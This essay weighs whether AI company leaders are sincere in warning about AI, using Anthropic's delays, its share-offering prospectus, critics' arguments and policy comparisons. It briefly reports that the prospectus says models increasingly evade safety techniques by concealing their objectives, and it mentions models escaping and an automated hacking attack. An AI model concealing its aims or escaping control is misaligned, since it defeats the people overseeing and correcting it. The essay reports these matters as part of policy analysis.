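| Step | Cost to the company | Can it change its mind? | Can outsiders check? | Would a company acting only for advantage do it? |
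|---|---|---|---|---|
| June call for a verified pause | Almost none unless others agree | Yes | There is nothing to check yet | Probably |
| July petition | Almost none | Yes | Only the signatures | Probably |
| September endorsements | Almost none | Yes | Only the words | Probably |
| OpenAI's postponed listing | Later access to investors' money | Yes | Yes | Quite possibly |
| Embedded evaluators | Secrets and failures may come out | Yes, but people would notice | Yes, as far as the evaluators can publish | Less likely |
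| Holding back the Mythos models, February to June | Months of sales and part of a lead | Not for the months already lost | The dates but not the reason | Less likely |
| Six-week training delay | Part of a short lead | Yes | Hardly | Possibly |
| 14-day wait | Slower research | Yes | Only through evaluators | Less likely |
| Moving over 100 staff | Slower work on capabilities | Yes | Only through evaluators | Possibly, if better security pays |

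The statements required little sacrifice because they described what companies should do if rivals or governments did it too. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's leaders really fear their technology. If sincere leaders would call for a coordinated pause with probability 0.9, and cynical ones with probability 0.8, the June call raises the listener's estimate to only 53%. If sincere leaders would hold back a finished, valuable model with probability 0.6, and cynical ones with probability 0.2, seeing them do so raises the estimate from 50% to 75%. The listener would need to hear more than nine independent statements like the June call to move as far. These probabilities are invented, but holding back a model would be stronger evidence of sincerity than calling for a pause under a wide range of other values.

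#### The models Anthropic held back

Amodei's best evidence of sincerity predates all the talk of pacing. In October Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised Anthropic's response to a backlash over its leaked AI safety bill. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied with a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

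Anthropic can't get back the months it withheld the model, and customers know when they first got access. But they can't confirm the reason for the delay, and a company short of computing power might also withhold an expensive model. The decision is better evidence that Amodei fears cyberattacks, which could bring lawsuits within weeks, than that he fears extinction. It also may not have slowed the race, because a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it for its own research.

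*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute with the Pentagon in which Anthropic also made a sacrifice for a principle. The government wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic is still fighting the designation in court. The refusal is hard to explain as greed, so it makes the company's other sacrifices somewhat more believable, but it isn't evidence of when Amodei expects AGI.

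#### Six weeks

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it.

The money at stake looks smaller. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. If the next model increased that by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost about $1.5 billion, less than 2% of the $81 billion the company had just raised by selling shares. The cost could be much higher if customers left for a rival in the meantime. But model weights are among the most valuable things Anthropic owns, so a company with no interest in humanity's survival might also wait six weeks to prevent their theft.

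Outsiders can't easily tell whether there was a delay. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody at the company would probably expose a sham delay. That is plausible because the company employs so many people who worry about AI, but confirmation of the original schedule by the embedded evaluators would be better evidence.

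The delay may also achieve very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is low because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run that starts in January will probably be better than the one they would have started in November.

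A costly step can be evidence of sincerity even if it has little effect. If a six-week delay cost Anthropic a billion dollars, that would be evidence of what Amodei believes, though the world might gain only three days from it. It would also be evidence about his timeline, because someone who thought dangerous AI was twenty years away would have little reason to pay for extra security and alignment work on the next model.

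#### Fourteen days

The shorter wait may matter more. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait for every new model, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Research would always depend on slightly older models, and the delays would add up because slower research also delays the next models, which would have sped up research.

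Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long, which gives a rough idea of how long a delay he will accept for safety when his rivals don't have to wait. He calls the 14 days an experiment and says the period may grow.

Amodei has asked Congress not to stop states from passing laws stricter than the federal one in most areas. He also says that complying with the federal law shouldn't protect AI companies from being sued when they fail to take reasonable care. A company seeking favourable rules would probably have left these requests out. Baker suspected that the companies were frightening politicians partly to get protection from liability, but Amodei has asked for the opposite. The request required no sacrifice from him, but his critics can now quote it if Anthropic's lobbyists later ask for such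 protection.

### The race in the same months

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra nine days before Amodei's September essay, and Anthropic's position with business customers was under threat. Astra soon accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expense management company, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On 19 September, a week after Amodei had asked everyone to slow down, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. The report isn't evidence that the company cut corners, since none of its three sources said that Anthropic planned to bring a release forward, and one said the model's safety was part of the discussion.

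A general slowdown would have helped Anthropic at that moment because it would have held back Astra while Anthropic still had much more revenue, at an annual rate of $65 billion against OpenAI's $40 billion. Altman endorsed the idea while his own product was gaining, which makes his support slightly better evidence of sincerity, but he gave up nothing by endorsing it.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. They were up to 30% faster than the previous versions and cost 20% less, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Launches Powerful New Models Ahead of Wall Street Debut* (2026). The release broke no promise, because Amodei had warned in September that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan. He could therefore truthfully say he was pacing development while stronger models kept appearing. Anthropic's halt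 to general releases must have either begun after Fable 5.2 or made an exception for it.

Google DeepMind also continued developing its models. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's second essay, the company attributed a leap in its Gemini models' performance to self-improvement. Hassabis, now the company's chair, had endorsed an essay that gave self-improvement as one of its two main reasons for slowing down.

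#### The share offerings

Three AI companies had filed for share offerings by June, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Musk's SpaceX listed that month, Anthropic listed on 19 November, and OpenAI is now likely to follow in 2027. Anthropic's offering was the largest on record.

OpenAI's postponement of its share sale can be verified, but Altman's explanation, that concerns about safety made it an ill-advised time, is ambiguous. He may have thought it wrong to take on the pressures of a public company during a dangerous period, or he may have thought nervous investors would pay less. Rising interest rates had also made investors more interested in early profits, which would give even a company with no safety worries a good reason to wait. Postponing the sale does not in itself slow the training of models, and it spares OpenAI from having to publish a list of the risks it faces.

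Anthropic's second essay came less than two weeks after its stock market debut, so the delay couldn't have reduced the $81 billion the company had already raised. The shares rose by 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The article doesn't give a cause, and the rise may have had nothing to do with the essay. If investors did welcome the delay, though, it cost Amodei and his colleagues less than it seemed to, because they own a lot of shares.

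Anthropic also had a political reason to act. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing. A company that expects new laws has an interest in looking responsible before lawmakers write them.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains its prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors. American law lets investors sue over a registration statement that misstates a material fact or leaves one out, so companies write these documents much more carefully than essays or interviews.

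Anthropic's filing warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to sell shares. Ortutay (2026) points out in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that these disclosures fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

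But shareholders who lose money sue over dangers that a company failed to mention, and almost never over dangers it mentioned that didn't materialise. Lawyers therefore include every risk they can think of, and a long list is mostly evidence of their caution. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's, but also 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that isn't accused of endangering humanity.

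The specific admissions are more useful. Anthropic tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warns that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company trying to make its product sound powerful would be unlikely to say that it may be losing the ability to test that product.

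In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing almost the opposite way from Nolan. He thinks it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, this counts against the theory that fear is a sales pitch, because Anthropic made itself sound as much like a normal company as it could when it had the most to sell. It would also mean that investors got a calmer account than readers of Amodei's essays. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

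#### What the filing implies about timelines

On timing, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models could develop so quickly that it can't put adequate safety measures in place. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that it claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Neither the warning nor the plan comes with a date. The legal protection for many companies' forecasts doesn't extend to a first share offering, so a wrong prediction of powerful AI by 2027 would have been expensive.

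Anthropic's revenue forecast offers an indirect test of its sincerity. The company has shown investors a projection of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, about three times its annual rate at the end of July. That rate had risen sevenfold in the previous seven months. Tripling in two years would be very fast for most businesses, but it is modest for a company whose head thinks AI will probably match Nobel Prize winners across many fields by early 2029. The forecast may be deliberately cautious, and a shortage of chips could limit sales even if the models improve as he expects. Still, it is some evidence of how confident Anthropic is in its timeline.

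Anthropic's more formal documents have previously made more modest claims than its employees. According to Fudan University's summary, the June report on self-improvement put Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May, although the head of Claude Code had already claimed "pretty much 100%" in January. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the report's is lower even though it is from four months later.

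The filing also conflicts with the essays. In September Amodei wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", and by Mowshowitz's account the prospectus presented it as the basis of the business six weeks later. Amodei answers that self-improvement is a matter of degree. He would allow AI to write code for filtering data, for example, but would forbid models that build their successors without human understanding. The distinction is reasonable, but a company that expects to lose unless it automates its research will be tempted to apply it loosely.

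Mowshowitz also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit evaluators but slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, the company delayed a training run on its own. This counts in Amodei's favour, because he did more than his company had told investors to expect.

He also has fewer excuses than most chief executives for going too fast. The founders will keep effective control of the company, so shareholders can't easily force it to hurry. Mowshowitz says it already had $131 billion on hand before the offering, so waiting wouldn't bankrupt it. However, it has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power. It will need a great deal of revenue to pay for that, which will make a long delay much harder than a short one.

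### The dare and the refusals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics of the July petition had already complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop on its own.

The dare is a good test of sincerity, and by the end of November Anthropic had partly met it. But it doesn't account for the reason the companies gave for wanting the government involved, which is that rivals who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking competition law. Even three sincere executives couldn't simply arrange a slowdown among themselves. A company can act alone, but a sincere one might still decide against it. In an example from a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Amodei thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if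 his company leads and only 60% if another does, so he would make the world more dangerous by dropping out. That reasoning is valid, but nearly every founder in the industry seems to believe that AI is more likely to turn out well if his own company leads.

Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang refused to join the call for a slowdown. Both had obvious commercial reasons: Meta was trying to catch up with the leaders, and Nvidia sells the chips they all use. Their refusals make the endorsements slightly more meaningful, since they show that heads of AI companies could say no without much trouble. The refusals also support Amodei's claim that voluntary restraint will not be enough. Musk's endorsement is the weakest evidence of sincerity, because he started an AI company soon after signing the 2023 letter.

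Mowshowitz, who has followed these companies closely for years, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no real choice in ways that aren't obvious. His *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) calls the safety standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". It also cites Amodei's admission that a company can raise its rivals' standards from second place, though less powerfully than from first. If so, Anthropic could let someone else lead, keeping much of its good influence while doing less to speed up the race. Outsiders could easily see this sacrifice, and a company acting only for advantage would find it very unattractive, so it would be a far more convincing signal than a six-week delay. When OpenAI pulled ahead in September, Anthropic discussed how to respond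 with a new model.

### Pacing as a substitute for a pause

Lifland calls Amodei's second essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. He supports the proposals for risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, and he likes the idea of a waiting period, partly because it gives companies practice at slowing down. His group estimates that a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The group generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland would make the wait longer.

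Lifland's main objection is that pacing would add months when the problem needs years. Amodei expects a great deal from an extra year or two of alignment work, but Lifland doesn't believe researchers are that close to knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping them. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as he could without falling behind.

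Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That might be just long enough for a year of extra work, but not for the many years Lifland thinks are necessary, so he expects safety to require an agreement with Beijing.

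## Partial trust, and policies that hold on either reading

Lifland shares Amodei's alarm but wants a far longer slowdown. Most pause campaigners likewise believe what Amodei, Altman and Hassabis say about how soon AGI will arrive and how dangerous it could be, but disagree with them about what to do.

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may get ahead of people, under which laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The same day, Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. VandeHei and Allen (2026) conclude in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that "Maybe we should believe them", but David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Both reactions could be right, because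 an executive can be correct that AI may slip out of control and still propose rules that suit his company.

### When partial trust is consistent

How far to trust an executive depends on how much more he knows than his listeners and what he gains if they believe him. A patient may believe a surgeon's diagnosis but get a second opinion on whether to operate, because the surgeon knows the disease well but also earns money from operations.

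The executives know more than outsiders, but mostly about the near future. The leading laboratories work with models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios points out, and have early training data on future models months in advance. Amodei can therefore judge better than outsiders whether next spring's model will be able to hack into a bank. He has much less of an advantage in predicting what AI will do in 2029, and none on treaties or Chinese politics.

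They also have more at stake in the remedy. In May 2023, days after telling Congress that AI needed regulation, Altman published his post on superintelligence, at a time when OpenAI had no such product to sell. On his blog Jabberwocking, Kevin Drum objected in *Should AI be regulated?* that Altman wanted special rules only for AI considerably beyond AGI, so in practice he wanted nothing regulated.

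| Executive's claim | Does he know more than outsiders? | Does he gain if people believe it? | How much to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model can do a certain task | Much more | Often | A lot, since outsiders can soon check |
| AGI will arrive in two or three years | Somewhat more | Yes | A little |
| AGI could be catastrophic | Somewhat more | Disputed | Some |
| AI will cure most diseases in a decade | Slightly more | Yes | A little |
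| A pause is infeasible | No | Yes | Hardly at all |

Campaigners can therefore trust Amodei's warnings more than his opinion of a pause without contradicting themselves. They have less reason to trust his predicted dates for AGI, because a company raising money benefits from predicting an early date, just as it benefits from avoiding a pause.

Amodei's view of the danger is also hard to separate from his view of the remedy. He calls a pause undesirable partly because he thinks people can build AI safely, which is a technical judgement of the same kind as his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of disaster. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. That is a fair reason to reject the optimism, but a campaigner who rejects it for that reason should also ask for the argument behind the 10% to 25% estimate.

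#### Picking quotations

Campaigners who partly trust an executive are cherry-picking quotations if nothing the executive says could count against their view. If an executive is 60% likely to issue a warning when the danger is real and 40% likely when it isn't, hearing a warning should raise a 30% estimate of the danger to 39%, and not hearing one should lower it to 22%. A campaigner who treats Altman's alarm as inside knowledge and his calmer remarks as public relations makes only the upward adjustment.

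ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* collects statements about the dangers of AI from 2014 to 2025. They include Musk's 2018 remark that AI is "far more dangerous than nukes" and Hassabis's February 2025 remark that it seems "insane" to say there is nothing to worry about. The dates show that some of these men have worried for a long time. But a collection of warnings can't show how often the same people were reassuring, and someone could compile an equally accurate page of Altman's cheerful remarks. It also can't show what these people wanted governments to do.

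Connor Leahy avoided this problem when he told Canadian MPs that the companies advertise superintelligence as their main goal and "go to parties and brag" about building it (transcript on openparliament.ca). The MPs only had to accept that executives were trying to do what they said they were, without trusting their forecasts or policy advice.

### The same test for sceptics and racers

The companies' promises of benefit usually deserve more suspicion than their warnings, though some people dismiss the warnings as hype and accept the promises. A promise to cure most diseases helps sell AI, whereas critics and defenders disagree about whether a warning does. The promises and warnings also rest on the same forecast. Amodei expects the cures because he expects AI with the abilities of a great many brilliant scientists, and an AI that could design those medicines could probably help somebody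 design a pathogen.

There are two consistent ways to believe in the benefits and not the danger. One is to expect only modest benefits from tools much like those already on sale, which is roughly what Newport does. The other is to argue that very capable AI will stay under control, but that requires evidence about the technology, which accusing Amodei of salesmanship doesn't provide.

The Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* rejects Amodei's warnings, mentions that analysts call them "doom trolling", and calls open-source models key to winning the "tech race". This position is consistent if winning means selling more software and chips than China. But if winning means gaining a decisive advantage from enormously powerful AI, the article relies on the same forecast of power that makes the warnings plausible.

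Others accept short timelines and conclude that the United States must hurry to beat China. They take the executives' dates but leave out the danger, which affects whether racing is worthwhile. Suppose a Chinese victory would be half as bad as extinction, and racing would cut the chance of a Chinese victory from 40% to 20%. That is worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, so racing makes sense only if it adds less than 10 points to that risk. Pause advocates have to make the same calculation, because if the dates are right, another country might build AGI first.

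Amodei takes both dangers seriously, and wants export controls on chips as well as talks with Beijing. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with him about export controls but doesn't think treating China so aggressively as an adversary will lead to good outcomes. The two governments can evidently agree on something, since the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay.

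### Karpf's case against Amodei's remedy

The most developed argument for partial trust, and the most hostile to the executives, comes from Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University and has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos. He advises taking Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) responds to Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's warning. He thinks the insiders believe what they say, but he sees them as ideologues from the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clearer thinking, who have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. This is a good reason not to count ten worried Anthropic employees as ten independent witnesses. The argument is weaker against Hinton and Bengio, who were established AI researchers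 long before that community existed.

A week later, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf turned to Amodei's call to slow down. He grants that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but says he can't grant the same to Altman or Musk. He also agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first when they conflict with his concern, and his evidence is that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

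Oddly, Altman passes that test of character, while the man Karpf trusts more fails it. Altman had just confirmed that OpenAI would not go public that year, citing safety. He may have had other reasons, but in that case the timing of a share sale is weak evidence of either man's conscience.

#### Desks at Anthropic

Karpf is more persuasive on the details of Amodei's plan. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills, a desk in the same office and a fifth of the pay would eventually apply to join the company. If Anthropic's own backers matched the salaries, the evaluators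 would depend on the people they were supposed to check. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud Andersen failed to stop as its auditor.

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic supports parts of both views. METR reported that AI was speeding up the company's research, which is concerning. But Anthropic chose which evidence to redact, whereas a bank can't redact its supervisor's report to the regulator.

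As an alternative, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) proposes holding AI companies legally liable whenever their products hack websites. Karpf argues that if officials strictly enforced such a law, the companies would slow themselves down to avoid ruinous fines. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already be much more aggressive. Khan also takes the risk of human extinction seriously. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, in 2023 she put the chance of AI killing us all at "maybe, like, 15 percent."

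#### Where the argument runs out

Karpf underestimated how much legal compulsion Amodei would accept. In June, Amodei had already suggested letting the government block the release of models it judged too risky, a plan The New Republic mocked as a rich man's scheme to stop his own products from wiping everyone out. In November, he asked for laws requiring audits and embedded evaluators. But he hasn't asked for the punishing fines that Karpf wants, which Karpf predicted no AI company would request.

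Liability also works better for the harms Karpf believes in than for extinction, which would leave no plaintiffs. Lawsuits are also slow. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls telling the Senate in 2023 that litigation can take a decade or more. Senator Josh Hawley answered that the threat of a suit is itself powerful, which is true if executives expect to be around to pay damages. Marcus wants both liability and regulation, as in aviation, and criticises people such as Sacks who present liability as a reason to do without regulation.

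Karpf asks which government would do the regulating, but he can't answer the question. He expects nothing sensible from the Trump administration and thinks that rebuilding official expertise will take a long time, so he wants to slow the industry in the meantime by opposing data centres. By that reasoning, the strict federal enforcement he calls for a week later can't come soon either. State governments and courts could handle some of the enforcement, as California's suit against OpenAI suggests. A pause would require even more of the federal government, which would have to inspect data centres and negotiate with China.

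### The "either way" argument

People who can't decide whether the executives are sincere may not have to, because the public needs protection from false claims if the executives are exaggerating and from the product if they are right.

Several writers have come close to this argument. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) proposes a "fourth camp" of people who think AI executives may be trying to fool us and AI may kill us anyway. Bengio told Canadian MPs that nobody can predict the future, so governments should invest in seeing "through this fog better" and avoid the catastrophic cases (transcript on openparliament.ca).

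In Newport's account, a false belief about AGI is itself a cause of danger. He thinks a mistaken belief in superintelligence made OpenAI careless enough to run the experiments behind the Hugging Face attack. He compares them to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He wants outsiders to intervene because he doesn't expect the companies to reform.

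#### Protection from false claims

Securities law already punishes some exaggeration about AI, known as "AI washing". In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over claims about their use of AI. Investors filed 51 AI-related class actions over five years, most of them alleging that a company had overstated or misrepresented its AI, according to Fortune (2026).

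These laws would rarely apply to a prediction of AGI. The consultancy Keystone explains that courts often dismiss fraud claims over statements too vague to prove true or false. Its example is Align Technology, the maker of Invisalign, which had called China a "great growth market". The phrase "coming into view" is at least as vague. A sincere forecast that turns out to be wrong isn't fraud either, and securities law protects investors, not everyone who might lose a job or be alarmed by a headline.

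Better disclosure rules would help more, by making companies publish the evidence for what they say their models can do. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the SEC should issue AI-specific guidance. Opponents worry that new mandates would force companies to reveal fast-changing information that is hard to evaluate.

#### Which policies pass

| Policy | If the executives exaggerate | If they are right |
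|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results and incidents | Exposes inflated claims | Gives early warning |
| Outside audits | Check whether products work as advertised | Find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
| Liability for harm | Compensates victims of hacking and fraud | Encourages care, but can't repair a catastrophe |
| Power to block a release | Seldom needed, and open to misuse | Stops some dangerous models, but not those used internally |
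| Halt to training | Delays useful products for little safety | Buys time that may be essential |

People who call the warnings hype have long supported the policies near the top of the table. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute dismissed the 2023 extinction statement as "self-serving hype". The institute still wanted regulators to focus on transparency and accountability, and Amodei's proposed risk assessments and audits would provide some of both.

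Even these policies have a drawback if the executives are exaggerating. Sacks objects that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build small custom models can't. If an audit cost $5 million, Anthropic would pay less than 0.01% of its annual revenue, but a start-up with annual revenue of $10 million would pay half of it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that it keeps generic drugs off the market. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. So people who agree on audits may still disagree about whom to audit, depending on whether they believe the warnings.

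The case for a halt to training, unlike the case for audits, depends on how likely the executives are to be right. Suppose audits cost 1 unit and are worth 2 if the executives are exaggerating and 10 if they are right, so that audits are worthwhile either way. Suppose a halt costs 20 units and is worth nothing if the executives are exaggerating and 100 if they are right. The halt is then worthwhile only if the chance that they are right is above 20%. These figures are invented, but anyone who wants a halt needs an estimate of that chance, based on either trust in the executives or independent evidence. If a campaigner values the halt at 1,000 units instead, any chance above 2% is enough, but that is an argument for insuring against a small risk, and the halt is still not worthwhile if the executives are exaggerating.

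Newport's reasoning supports a measure between an audit and a halt. A regulator could forbid a particular reckless experiment, such as setting swarms of hacking agents loose behind weak barriers, without deciding when AGI will arrive. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned leaders against drastic policies based on uncertain assumptions about superintelligence and urged them to concentrate on more incremental problems. In 2023, that advice would have meant giving ordinary harms priority over escaping models. By late 2026 models had escaped, so the case for preventing escapes no longer depended on a theory about superintelligence.

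Broad support hasn't yet produced a law. On 29 September, the laboratories signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new legislation and no real enforcement.

### What relying on executives costs the campaign

If 2027 ends without AGI, opponents can quote campaign pages that printed "2026 or 2027". Amodei can explain what he got wrong because he knows how he made the forecast, but a campaigner who repeated it can only say that an expert was mistaken. People may then ask whether he was also mistaken about the danger. Campaigners can limit the damage by printing each forecast with its hedge and the date it was made, and by giving a reason for urgency that doesn't depend on the forecast.

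Quoting executives also gives them authority. A senator who learns from a pause campaigner that Amodei is a leading expert may reasonably ask Amodei what to do next, and he will advise against a pause. VandeHei and Allen's column shows how this can happen. They take the executives' fear very seriously, then describe only the companies' proposals and name no pause campaigner. Lawfare advises policymakers to consider Amodei's views with "healthy skepticism" because of his financial stake, which is harder if even his opponents present him as an authority.

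Insiders who leave can create similar problems. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, trusts neither Anthropic nor Coxon's account of it. He points out that Coxon seems to have worked there for only a few months and wrongly said that nothing leaks from the company, and he asks for harder evidence of what Coxon saw. Insiders who leave can also return. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026, as Axios reported. His fears may be the same as before, but campaigners can no longer describe him as an outsider.

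The executives' words can also put off people who want to restrain AI companies for other reasons. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the prospect of extinction by software "completely unsubstantiated" and thinks it distracts the press from corruption and from regulators that no longer function. He especially scorns Altman and Musk for using the fear to call for a slowdown. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, considers the companies' environmental damage a greater threat. The news site Zeteo presented that essay and one by Nate Soares as the two sides of the debate, although neither writer trusts the companies.

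These critics and pause campaigners can still work together on some things. Karpf tells opponents of data centres to use the insiders' warnings as one more argument, as long as they don't mistake the insiders for allies. The partnership has limits, because a local ban on data centres might satisfy people worried about their electricity bills while training continued elsewhere. A treaty on superintelligence would do nothing for someone whose insurer uses software to refuse medical care, one of Bode's worries.

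Bode does accept that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast and widespread, and he thinks the insiders' fear of it is mostly genuine. A campaigner who began with the Hugging Face attack would therefore have a better chance of persuading him than one who began with Altman. Campaigners have good reason to want people like him on their side, because Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before most of them had heard an executive mention extinction.
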